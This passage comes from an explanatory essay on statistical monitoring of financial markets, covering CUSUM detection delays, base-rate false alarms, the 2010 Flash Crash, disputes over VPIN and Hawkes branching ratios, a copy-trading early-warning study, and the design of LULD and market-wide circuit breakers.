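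The proofs assume that the readings are independent, that the change is abrupt and lasting, and that the designers know both distributions. Markets don't fully meet these assumptions. Bids that are thin at one second are usually still thin at the next, so ten readings may contain little more information than one. A program that treats them as independent counts the same evidence ten times, and its false alarms will come sooner than the e^h bound implies. Veeravalli and Banerjee give conditions under which a version of CUSUM for dependent data keeps the same kind of guarantee, but the designers then need to know how each reading depends on earlier ones.

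The false alarm rate also depends on the shape of the distribution. A reading of 6 adds 5.5 to the total in one step, most of the way to a threshold of 6.9. Such a reading would almost never occur in normally distributed data, but market data contain many more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. Halme and Koivunen warn that even small departures from the assumed model can seriously harm an optimal method, and they recommend robust versions that limit the influence of extreme readings. The harmful pattern is the hardest part of the model to specify in advance, and a detector tuned to the wrong change can respond slowly or miss the event.

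So the delays in the table are closer to a best case than a forecast. Within the theory, the only ways to get a faster alarm are to accept more false ones, take readings more often (if they add new information), or find data that show the harm more clearly. The last is usually the most promising, because doubling the size of the shift cuts the formula's delay to a quarter.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

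The mean time to a false alarm describes how the monitor behaves when nothing is wrong. The person who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real, which also depends on the base rate of real harm.

Suppose the monitor divides trading into short windows and judges each one separately. Harm occurs in one window in 100,000. The monitor raises an alarm in 99% of harmful windows and in 0.1% of harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability of harm once an alarm has sounded:

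P(harm | alarm) = P(harm) × P(alarm | harm) / [P(harm) × P(alarm | harm) + P(no harm) × P(alarm | no harm)]

With these numbers, it is 0.00001 × 0.99 / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001), or about 1%.

Reducing false positives helps far more here than raising the detection rate, which people who build monitors tend to work on. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001% raises the share of alarms that are real from about 1% to about 50%, while raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% leaves that share at about 1%.

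Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from two break-ins. Even with a detector that caught every break-in, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would leave only about 2% of alarms genuine. For two thirds of them to be genuine, the rate would have to be 1 in 100,000, and Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve this while catching at least half of the break-ins. Intruders can also take advantage of guards who are used to false alarms. Axelsson notes that burglars know to defeat an alarm system in the daytime, when the staff are used to hearing it go off for no reason.

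The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, but it is less informative than it seems because harm was already unlikely. The probability of harm in a given window starts at one in 100,000 and falls to about one in ten million if there is no alarm.

When an alarm that is right 1% of the time goes off, harm is about a thousand times more likely than it was before the alarm. That is enough to justify a second check, but too weak a reason to stop trading in a share.

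### Thousands of securities, every second

False alarms add up even faster when a monitor covers the whole market. If it checks 8,000 securities once a second for a trading day of 6.5 hours, it performs 187 million tests. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would give about 187,000 false alarms a day, and even a rate of one in a million would give 187. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. It is easy to overlook if designers state the error rate per test while staff have to handle a full day's alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* draws a similar distinction between errors per token and errors per document, which differ by a factor of the document's length.

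CUSUM's delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so monitoring many securities slows detection less than one might expect. For a single share, with one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the formula gives a delay of 14 seconds in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. Allowing one false alarm a day across all 8,000 securities requires a threshold h of about 19 and raises the delay to 38 seconds. Allowing only one in a trading year of 252 days raises it to 49 seconds. The extra 35 seconds compared with the single share might matter a lot in a two-minute crash, but accepting them greatly reduces false alarms.

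The average of one false alarm a day is misleading, however, if securities move together. When surprising economic news arrives, bids may thin out in thousands of stocks at once. The monitor could go weeks without a false alarm and then raise several thousand in one minute, when its staff are busiest.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that this rate is 100% in the worst case for any detector with a finite mean time to a false alarm, however long. If no security ever changes, the detector will still raise an alarm eventually, and everything it reports at that moment is false.

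They divide the error rate by the expected monitoring time and call the ratio "error over patience". An operator who will accept a 5% false discovery rate over a 23,400-second trading day would set the limit at 0.05/23,400, or about 2 in a million per second. The false discovery rate then stays within 5% whenever the operator stops to report, as long as the expected monitoring time is no more than a day. They also give a procedure that meets such limits, in which strong evidence in several streams lowers the threshold for the others. In simulations with fixed change times, it reported more of the true changes, and sooner, than a version of CUSUM with thresholds adjusted over time.

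#### Pooling evidence from many shares

Monitoring many streams can also help. Suppose a slump shifts the readings of 100 shares by only 0.1 standard deviations each. If the readings of different shares are independent, their evidence adds up, and the combined D is 100 × 0.005, or 0.5, the same as for one share shifted by a full standard deviation. The delay at one false alarm per million falls from 2,800 seconds to 28, so a monitor could detect a market-wide problem that is barely detectable in any one share.

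Shares usually move together, so a hundred of them provide much less than a hundred times the evidence of one. The calculation assumes that the designers know which shares the slump will affect and by how much. Halme and Koivunen give a formula for the extra evidence needed when a monitor must estimate the size of the change in each of K streams, which is about (K/2) × ln(ln γ) nats in the worst case. With 100 shares and one false alarm per million (γ = 1,000,000), this comes to 131 nats, on top of the 13.8 needed when the designers have full information. The formula is only approximate at such numbers, but the extra evidence needed is clearly large.

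Pooling also makes the alarm less specific. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that global detectors can act sooner because they don't have to decide which streams have changed. A global alarm is enough for halting the whole market, but it doesn't help an exchange decide which share to pause.

### Letting costs set the threshold

So far the false-alarm rate has been a free choice, but in practice it should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma in computer security. Acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

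For a single decision, suppose an unnecessary halt in one share costs traders a total of $1 million, and failing to halt a real collapse costs $50 million. A halt is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%, so the alarm with a 1% chance of being right doesn't justify one. The same alarm would justify a milder measure that costs $100,000 when unnecessary, if it prevented the same loss, because the threshold would then be about 0.2%. A monitor can therefore have several thresholds, with a less expensive response at each lower one.

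A continuous monitor can also wait for the next reading, so its designers have to price delay. Call the cost of a false alarm F, the loss for each reading of delay L, and the chance that harm begins at any given reading r. With CUSUM, the average cost per reading is then roughly

F × e^(−h) + r × L × h/D

The first term shrinks as h rises and the second grows. The total is lowest at h = ln(F × D / (r × L)).

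If a false halt costs $1 million, each second of delay costs $100,000, and a slump strikes the share once in 1,000 trading days, with D at 0.5 as before, the best h is about 18.6. This gives a delay of 37 seconds and one false halt in 5,000 trading days. These dollar figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. If each second of delay instead costs $1 million, the best delay falls by only about four seconds, to 33, but the best rate of false halts rises tenfold, to one in 500 trading days. A bad estimate of costs or of the base rate therefore changes the best delay little but the best rate of false halts a lot.

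The formula assumes that each second of delay does the same harm, which is doubtful in a selling cascade, where each sale can trigger the next. Halme and Koivunen describe Vincent Poor's version of CUSUM for losses that compound. If the loss from delay grows by a factor β with each reading, the program adds ln β to every score. At 10% growth per reading, ln β is about 0.095, so an average slump reading adds 0.595 to the total instead of 0.5. The threshold then has to rise to keep the false alarm rate the same.

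False alarms and missed collapses also hurt different people. An exchange that halts a share without good reason loses fees and hears from angry members the same day. If it fails to halt a real collapse, investors bear most of the loss. An exchange that considered only its own interests would probably choose a higher threshold than the public would want, which is a reason for regulators to have a say in it.

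### When a second monitor helps

Adding a second monitor can improve on an alarm that is right 1% of the time, provided the two monitors' errors are independent. If both have the same error rates and the operator acts only when both raise an alarm, the joint false-positive rate falls to one in a million, while detection falls only to 98%. About 91% of joint alarms are genuine.

The whole improvement depends on the errors being different.

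| How often the second monitor repeats a false alarm of the first | Share of joint alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time (independent errors) | 91% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| Always | 1% |

Two monitors that use the same feed and the same baseline will probably both be wrong on the afternoon before a public holiday. If both rely on the same AI model, they can also misread the same headline, so sharing a model is a problem for monitors as well as for traders. It might be better to pair an order-book monitor with one that uses brokers' records of who is selling, since a thin book before a holiday would not affect those records in the same way.

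The operator could instead act when either monitor raises an alarm. This catches more events, but it nearly doubles the false positives if the monitors' errors are independent. When harm is rare, that is usually not worth it unless the two monitors look for different kinds of harm.

### Computing and network delay

The delays so far include only the time needed to gather evidence. The data also have to reach the monitor, the monitor has to process them, and the instruction to halt has to reach the exchange. Suppose these steps take 20, 5 and 20 milliseconds. Their total of 45 milliseconds hardly matters when the statistical delay is 14 seconds, so a faster computer would be a waste of money. But if the monitor could take 1,000 readings a second, each with new information, the statistical delay would be 14 milliseconds, and the other steps would account for three quarters of the total delay.

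A CUSUM update requires little more than one addition and one comparison, while a large AI model that reads order messages and news might take a second or more. A fixed delay of one second is tolerable for many purposes, but a growing queue is more dangerous because trading messages multiply during a crash. If a model can process 1,000 messages a second and 3,000 arrive each second, the backlog after 30 seconds is 60,000 messages, and the newest will wait a minute. To avoid this, the operator can run CUSUM on everything and send the model only messages about securities whose CUSUM totals are rising.

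## Warning signs before a crash

Quickest-detection theory measures delay from the moment the harm begins. A monitor could gain minutes or even days if warning signs appeared beforehand, and researchers have proposed several. The best known come from work on the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

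The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, wrote the official report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timeline and adds an analysis of records that link every E-mini trade to a trading account.

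At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day of high volatility and thinning liquidity, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program's target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, so the exchange's staff could see every order, but they could not see the 9% rule or how many contracts the company still had to sell.

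That rule tied the program's speed to volume, which is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. Some of the early buyers were high-frequency traders (HFTs), firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds or less. They passed contracts around quickly. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) describes the result as "hot potato" volume. Each resale raised the volume, and a program with a 9% target sells faster when volume rises. Over the whole crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. Anyone who knew the rule could have foreseen this feedback, but an outsider would have seen only busy trading, which usually goes with good liquidity.

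By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. A monitor tracking the gap between the best bid and the best offer would have detected little, because the gap was at its minimum of 0.25 points for most of that hour, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner. The quantity of bids was a far better sign. At 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program alone would have used them up in 24 seconds.

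The E-mini's price then dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second, as several participants sold 1,100 contracts in total. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. It had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% in the next 23.

A monitor that covered only the E-mini might have stopped its alarm at this point, while many shares were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors, some of whom, like the funds in the invented cascade, had left instructions to sell if the price dropped. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. For more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late or worse,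 while its private feeds had an average delay of 0.008 seconds, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). A monitor using the public feed could have treated old prices as current during the worst of the fall.

After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. A sale at 59% below that price therefore stood. The SEC counted 286 affected securities, and the Associated Press put the number of cancelled trades at nearly 21,000.

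Explaining the crash took months, and people still disagreed afterwards. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, the preliminary findings came out on 18 May, the full report on 30 September and the recommendations in February 2011. Golub and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data firm, blamed a flood of quotes and delayed data feeds. Nanex argued that the fund's program had waited for buyers to accept its offers and had sold mostly after the low point. The official figures are consistent with that timing, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that HFTs did not cause the crash but worsened it by taking the last contracts at the best bids ahead of slower traders. American prosecutors later cited spoofing by the London trader Navinder Sarao as another factor.

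If experts with complete records can't agree on the cause of a crash, a live monitor is unlikely to identify it in 13 minutes. Monitoring for symptoms, such as disappearing bids, would work better.

### How VPIN measures one-sided trading

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) claimed in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* to have found a much earlier symptom. Their measure, the Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading (VPIN), shows how one-sided recent trading has been, and they reported that it rose in the hours and days before the crash.

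In theory, market makers lose money to traders who know where the price is heading. If the losses become too large, market makers withdraw their offers and liquidity disappears. Nobody can see directly which traders are informed, but informed traders should all be on the same side of the market, while other people's purchases and sales should roughly cancel out.

Suppose informed traders trade μ contracts, all in one direction, in a fraction α of periods, while other customers buy ε contracts and sell ε contracts in every period. The average volume per period is αμ + 2ε. If the other customers' orders cancel exactly, the average difference between buying and selling is αμ. Dividing that difference by the average volume gives αμ/(αμ + 2ε), the share of trading that comes from informed traders.

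To estimate this ratio from market data, a program does the following:

1. It cuts the sequence of trades into buckets of equal volume V. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, explains that the measure's authors consider a fixed volume a more consistent gauge of arriving information than a fixed length of time.
2. It estimates how much of each bucket came from buyers who accepted an offer (B) and how much from sellers who accepted a bid (S).
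3. It averages the absolute difference between B and S over the last n buckets and divides by V.

VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + … + |Bₙ − Sₙ|) / (n × V)

Here is an invented example with five buckets of 1,000 contracts.

| Bucket | Time to fill | Bought | Sold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 520 | 480 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 minutes | 450 | 550 | 100 |
| 3 | 5 minutes | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| 4 | 3 minutes | 300 | 700 | 400 |
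| 5 | 1 minute | 150 | 850 | 700 |

The differences add up to 1,440, so VPIN is 1,440/5,000, or 0.29. The next bucket replaces bucket 1. If it contains 100 purchases and 900 sales, VPIN jumps to 0.44. Buckets fill quickly in a busy market, so VPIN updates more often when faster monitoring is needed.

VPIN doesn't show whether purchases or sales dominate, so a high value could as easily precede a rally as a crash. It also can't distinguish informed traders from one large customer who splits up an order. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) treats a related measure of its own as an upper limit for this reason. The fund that sold on 6 May was hedging, which requires no inside knowledge, yet its 35,000 sales would have raised VPIN. This may not matter for monitoring, because heavy one-sided selling can exhaust the bids whatever the seller knows.

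### Whether VPIN gave a warning

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko tested the claim and rejected it. In a 2011 passage quoted by the magazine strategy+business, they wrote that VPIN had reached its all-time high after the Flash Crash, not before it. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they argue that the way VPIN is built ties it to trading volume and volatility. Once they control for current volume and volatility, VPIN adds nothing to a forecast of future volatility.

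The connection comes partly from step 2. A later version of VPIN splits the volume of each short interval into purchases and sales according to the price change, instead of examining individual trades. The estimated share of purchases is Φ(ΔP/σ), where ΔP is the price change, σ is its usual standard deviation, and Φ is the probability that a normally distributed number falls below the given value. If the price drops by one standard deviation, the formula counts 16% of the volume as purchases and 84% as sales, a difference of 68 percentage points. A drop of two standard deviations gives a difference of 95 points. Large price moves therefore raise VPIN even if buyers and sellers started equal numbers of trades. A talk summary from Imperial College London attributes all of VPIN's success in forecasting short-term volatility to classification errors of this sort. It adds that the VIX, an index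 of expected volatility calculated from option prices, already contains whatever information VPIN has.

VPIN's inventors replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A Comment* (2012) that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate", and in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A rejoinder* (2014) that independent research, and even the critics' own results, refuted the claim that VPIN doesn't work. Their objection about methodology has some merit, because Andersen and Bondarenko themselves found that VPIN's relation to volume and volatility depends on the exact implementation. But people monitoring a market already have volume and volatility, so VPIN helps them only if it adds information, and here the critics have the better argument. In October 2026, Adadurov and colleagues still described the two sides as disagreeing.

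The Imperial summary recommends watching the order book directly. The events of 6 May support this, but one crash isn't enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, which depends on how often the book becomes that thin without a crash.

### Price changes that trigger more price changes

VPIN looks at the direction of trading. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, looked instead at timing, to estimate how much of a market's activity is a response to its own earlier activity. They borrowed the Hawkes process, a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. The expected rate of price changes at time t is

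λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the rate of price changes due to outside news, and the sum runs over all earlier price changes, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the rate by an amount h that fades with time. The area under h is the branching ratio n, the average number of further price changes that each one triggers directly.

If each price change directly triggers n others on average, one piece of news leads to an average of n + n² + n³ + … further changes, which adds up to n/(1 − n) when n is below 1. The share of all price changes that come from within the market is then n. With n at 0.3, ten outside events produce about 14 price changes in total. At 0.7 they produce about 33, and at 0.95 they produce 200. At 1 the average has no limit, so Filimonov and Sornette compare n to the measurements used to keep a nuclear plant from going critical.

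"Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets" uses a model to separate price changes triggered by earlier price changes from those caused by outside news. It fits the model to 24.3 million changes in the E-mini's mid-price, the point halfway between the best bid and the best offer, from 1998 to August 2010. The share due to outside news fell from about 70% in 1998 to under 30% from 2007 on. The paper also compares the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 with 27 April, when the market fell sharply after a downgrade of Greek government debt. The branching ratio, which measures the share of price changes triggered by earlier ones, rose on 6 May but not on 27 April. This suggests that it could distinguish a market reacting to itself from one reacting to news. That would help an exchange decide when to halt trading, but the comparison has only one case of each kind.

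Using the ratio as a live alarm would be harder. Filimonov and Sornette estimated it over windows of 10 to 30 minutes, and the fall on 6 May lasted 13 minutes. Their timestamps were also accurate only to the second, although the mid-price changed up to 194 times in one second during the crash. They spread the changes randomly within each second, and simulations showed that this caused only small errors in the ratio. But the data can't show which program responded to which within a second.

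Researchers later disputed whether the ratio changed at all. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a version of the model in which a price change can still trigger others hours or days later. They found n close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. The apparent rise could then be an effect of the ten-minute window, which makes the model treat a response to something an hour earlier as outside news. If faster computers merely made the same responses happen sooner, more of them would fall within the window, and the measured ratio would rise while the true one stayed the same.

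Filimonov and Sornette replied in 2015 that errors in the data and shifts in the background rate can push the estimated ratio towards 1 when the true value is much lower. If they are right, a burst of news could look like feedback. If Hardiman and colleagues are right, the market is always near the danger level, so a monitor can't use the ratio to tell a bad day from a good one. Either way, it is hard to choose a threshold for an alarm.

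### Tuning a detector to a few crises

Newer methods have similar trouble because there are few crashes to learn from. *Real-time identification of the onset of financial rogue waves* (Hayward, Lennon and Biancalana, 2026) compares jumps in market volatility to rogue waves, which are rare giant waves at sea. Their program smooths a daily volatility index and puts the last 80 trading days into an equation from wave physics. It raises an alarm when one number in the solution, the lowest eigenvalue, changes abruptly. They say this happens when smoothed volatility rises suddenly compared with the previous 80 days.

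The method was developed on the VIX and then tested on two other indices, the American VXO and the European VSTOXX. For each, the alarm threshold was set by repeated trials on the earlier years and then applied to the later ones. The detector found seven of eight major peaks in each index. Of its alarms, 63% for the VXO and 71% for the VSTOXX preceded a major peak.

These results look better than they are. The statistics cover each index's full history, including the years Hayward and colleagues used to set the threshold. They counted an alarm as a success if it came up to 240 trading days (more than 11 months) before a peak, and they did not compare their method with a simpler rule, such as an alarm whenever the VIX itself rises quickly.

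Hayward and colleagues say that the method does not predict crashes. In 2008 it raised its alarm on 18 September, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed but 18 trading days before smoothed volatility peaked, early enough that an investor could have used the warning. The method missed a 2018 peak in the VIX that built up over about two days, so daily data would be no use for warning of a 13-minute crash.

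#### Why past crashes flatter a detector

Suppose a team tries 200 indicators that have nothing to do with crashes, and each has a 20% chance of being high before any given crash. About 40 of them will appear to have predicted any one crash. With three crashes, the chance that at least one indicator was high before all of them is still 80%. With four it is 27%, and with ten it is practically zero. Each adjustment of a threshold, window or bucket size is another attempt, so a team can reach 200 without noticing. If a team chose an indicator after the Flash Crash, the fact that it "would have warned of the Flash Crash" is therefore very weak evidence that it can predict crashes.

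Even without any tuning, a small number of crashes leaves a detector's true detection rate uncertain. If it catches seven of eight crashes, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 47% to almost 100%.

*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) searched four and a half years of trading in a Bitcoin futures contract for falls of more than 3% within five minutes. It found 66, of which 43 also met its full test for a reversal. The 66 falls amount to about one in every 7,300 five-minute periods. At that base rate, about 12% of alarms would be correct from the monitor described earlier, with 99% detection and 0.1% false positives.

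In historical data, order flow, borrowing and outside shocks change together, so their effects are hard to separate. Pham and colleagues therefore studied them in a simulated market, using a language model to suggest how four types of trader behave. Crashes occurred in 17.6% of 500 runs. A simulation can produce as many crashes as a researcher wants, but only from the causes the researcher builds in. In this simulation, market makers withdraw when volatility passes a limit, so a detector trained on it would learn to look for that withdrawal and might miss crashes that develop differently. Pham and colleagues restrict their causal claims to the simulator.

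*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) describes another simulation, in which funds hold the same shares and have to sell when their losses grow. The results suggest that precautions taken before a crash may work better than reactions while it spreads, so a late warning may be less useful.

### A sealed test on Hyperliquid

The best test of early warning so far concerns the collapse of individual traders' accounts, which is far more common than a market crash. In copy trading, customers' accounts automatically repeat the trades of someone they have chosen, so if that trader is ruined, every follower is too. Many firms sell risk scores on the assumption that a trader's behaviour deteriorates before the losses arrive. Peng (2026) tested this assumption in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* on Hyperliquid,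 a crypto exchange with public trading records.

Peng started with all 37,895 addresses on the exchange's leaderboard and kept the 10,395 that had held at least $25,000 at some point before June 2025. Over the next 11 months, Peng counted an account as a blow-up if it lost more than 70% of its peak value and did not recover to 80% of that peak within 30 days. Trading losses also had to explain at least half of the drop. Peng excluded days when at least 3% of active traders collapsed, which left 2,621 blow-ups.

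Peng first looked for warning signs without any detector, in the 2,477 cases with enough data. A sign could be unusually high leverage (trading with borrowed money), adding to a losing position while leverage was high, or giving up stop orders, which close a position when losses reach a limit. No sign appeared in 69% of cases. In only 216 cases, or 9%, did a sign appear before the first 10% loss, with a median lead of about 13 days. In the remaining cases, roughly 22%, nearly all the signs came at the same time as that loss or after it.

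Peng then built a detector from three groups of measurements: exposure (such as leverage and trade size), discipline (such as the use of stop orders), and "tilt" (the emotional trading that can follow a loss). It used a sequential test that, like CUSUM, accumulates evidence and can be checked constantly. Peng chose the settings on one group of traders and froze them in a timestamped record before examining, only once, a separate group of 990 blow-ups and 404 stable traders. An alarm counted only if it came before the account had fallen 30% from its peak and before the exchange first forcibly closed a position.

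| Method | Stable traders wrongly flagged | Blow-ups caught early | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng's detector | 16 of 404 (4.0%) | 2.1% | 0.5 |
| Leverage unusually high for that trader | 30 (7.4%) | 10.5% | 1.4 |
| Losses accelerating | 91 (22.5%) | 22.7% | 1.0 |
| Leverage rising while adding to a losing position | 69 (17.1%) | 15.3% | 0.9 |

The last column is the alarm rate for traders who failed divided by the rate for stable traders, and an alarm is informative only if this ratio is well above 1. Peng's detector flagged stable traders about twice as often as those who were about to fail. This may be partly because stable traders had longer to set off an alarm. A score based on the strength of the evidence, instead of a yes-or-no alarm, ranked the two groups no better than chance. The detector had the lowest false-alarm rate of the four methods, but that alone doesn't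 show that it works, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have a false-alarm rate of zero.

An earlier version of the project reported a usable detector, but Peng traces that result to traders who had withdrawn their money. Withdrawals accounted for 65% of the apparent collapses at the new study's start date, and a detector can look good if many of its "collapses" are withdrawals. The mistake was unrelated to tuning, and more data alone would not have corrected it.

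Peng concludes that copy-trading firms should rely on a simple loss limit, which responds directly to the damage. That seems right for sudden failures. The study covers one exchange for 11 months, with only a rough measure of leverage, so better data might reveal more signs. It also deliberately excludes market-wide collapses, so it can't show whether those have precursors. But it counts against any monitor that watches agents one by one and relies on their behaviour drifting before they cause harm.

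### Crashes that last less than half a second

Single shares crash far more often than whole markets do. Golub and colleagues studied mini flash crashes, using Nanex's definition. The price must move at least ten times in one direction, up or down, without reversing, and by more than 0.8% in total within 1.5 seconds. They found 5,140 in four especially volatile months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. On average, the price moved 2.45% in 413 milliseconds, over about 19 trades. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered.

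A detector can be trained on thousands of cases instead of a handful of crashes. But any response within 413 milliseconds has to be automatic, and the monitor from the earlier examples, which takes one reading a second, would usually miss the whole event.

A monitor could count mini-crashes and treat a rising number as a sign of a fragile market. Johnson and colleagues, whose work Golub and colleagues discuss, examined 18,520 mini-crashes from 2006 to 2011. They found that large international banks were the most susceptible and suggested a hidden link between mini-crashes and the slow breakdown of the financial system in those years. The monthly counts only modestly support using mini-crashes as an early warning. There were 2,919 in October 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, but 491 in May 2010, the month of the Flash Crash. Monthly totals also can't show whether the number rose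 in the days before the Flash Crash on 6 May.

The two teams disagree about the cause. Johnson and colleagues blame the interaction of trading programs that act too fast for people to take part. Golub and colleagues blame the rules of the American market, especially those for intermarket sweep orders. Normally an exchange must pass an order on if another exchange has a better price. The sender of a sweep order takes on this responsibility and must also send orders to the other exchanges, but only to cover the best price at each one. The rest of the sweep order can then run through one exchange's book to much worse prices, even though other exchanges have more offers just behind their best ones. By Golub and colleagues' classification, sweep orders started 68% of the mini-crashes, and another 28% fitted neither of their two categories.

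If Golub and colleagues are right, a monitor can look for sweep orders before a crash, because these orders carry a label that the exchange can read on arrival. But flagging every order with that label would produce far too many false alarms. Golub and colleagues cite research that found sweep orders made up 32% of all volume during the Flash Crash, and most sweep orders do no harm. An exchange could instead compare each sweep order with the offers in its own book before executing it. In the invented sale of 2,000 shares, this check would have shown that the order would push the price down to $97.

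## Automatic trading halts

Exchanges have long used circuit breakers, which don't need warning signs. A program compares the latest price with a limit, and once the price reaches it, the exchange automatically stops or restricts trading, without anyone's approval. Nobody has to know why the price moved, so the disputes over VPIN and the causes of the Flash Crash don't affect how a circuit breaker works. Like Shewhart's rule from the 1920s, it needs only one reading past a fixed limit. Its main weakness is that the price has to move a long way first, so some people will already have sold at a bad price.

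### How limit up-limit down works

Since 2013, American exchanges have protected individual shares with limit up-limit down (LULD), a scheme they designed after the Flash Crash. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current limits. Suppose the share in the selling cascade example was issued by a large company and has been trading at $100.

1. **Reference price.** Two data processors, which combine the feeds of all the exchanges, average the prices of the last five minutes' trades. Here the average is $100. They replace the reference price only when a new one would differ by at least 1%, and they keep each one for at least 30 seconds.
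2. **Bands.** For most large companies the limits are 5% either side of the reference price, so $95 and $105. For most smaller companies they are 10%, and shares at $3 or less have wider ones. No venue may trade outside the bands.
3. **Limit state.** The first fund's sale takes the price to $97 and the second fund's takes it to $95, both within the bands. The third fund's program now tries to sell, but no bids remain at $95 or above, so its shares wait on offer at $95. The lowest offer now equals the lower band, and this starts a 15-second limit state. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues.
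4. **Pause.** If some of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a pause of at least five minutes, which applies to every American venue.
5. **Reopening auction.** The listing exchange collects orders and looks for the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose sellers offer 3,500 shares at any price, and buyers want 1,500 at up to $99 and another 2,000 at up to $98. At $99 only 1,500 shares would trade, while at $98 all 3,500 do. Everyone gets $98, which becomes the new reference price, with bands at $93.10 and $102.90.

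Other venues have to wait for this auction. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017), a pause lasts until the listing exchange reopens trading in the share.

The 15-second wait in step 3 is a second check on the alarm. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states but only 10,763 pauses, so about 89% of the first alarms cleared without a pause. Waiting for more evidence usually lets harm grow, but this delay adds little because nobody can sell below $95 in the meantime.

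There were about 43 trading pauses a day. Roughly two thirds were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more, while the thousand or so largest companies together had fewer than one a day. The LULD Plan Operating Committee concluded that the price bands need no adjustment. But it didn't count pauses that stopped a mistaken price separately from those that interrupted a justified one, so its counts can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

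LULD can also fail to respond when buyers disappear. Suppose the lower price band is $95, and market makers withdraw until the best bid is $94 and the best offer is $99. Nobody can sell at $94 because it is below the band, but no limit state begins because no offer has fallen to $95. This is called a straddle state, and it has no time limit. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found that 98.6% of straddle states between August 2014 and December 2016 lasted less than five minutes. But on an average day 141 lasted longer, 66 of them for at least half an hour. The listing exchange may declare a pause in such cases, but none had done so by late 2016.

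The committee counted about a million straddle states in 2025, only a third of them in the first 15 minutes of trading, yet it says they occur overwhelmingly at the opening. It regards them as much less significant than pauses.

### Halting the whole market

A separate rule covers the market as a whole. Once a second, one of the processors compares the S&P 500 index with its previous close. A fall of 7% stops all trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% does so again. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

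The exchanges have changed these thresholds several times, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advisers from trading and investment firms. The first limits, set in 1988, were falls in the Dow Jones index of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12% and 19%. As the index rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. In October 1997 the first limit, by then 350 points, halted trading after a fall of only 4.5%, and the second closed the market early, with the Dow down 7.2%. The exchanges decided that these limits were too sensitive and replaced them with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. The Dow then fell about 9% in the Flash Crash without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the limits to their present levels.

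Each change to the halt rules was a response to the latest surprise, so the rules are tuned to a few past crises. There is little other evidence to use. By the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group's count, the S&P 500 had fallen 7% below the previous close on only 16 days since 1962.

#### At night

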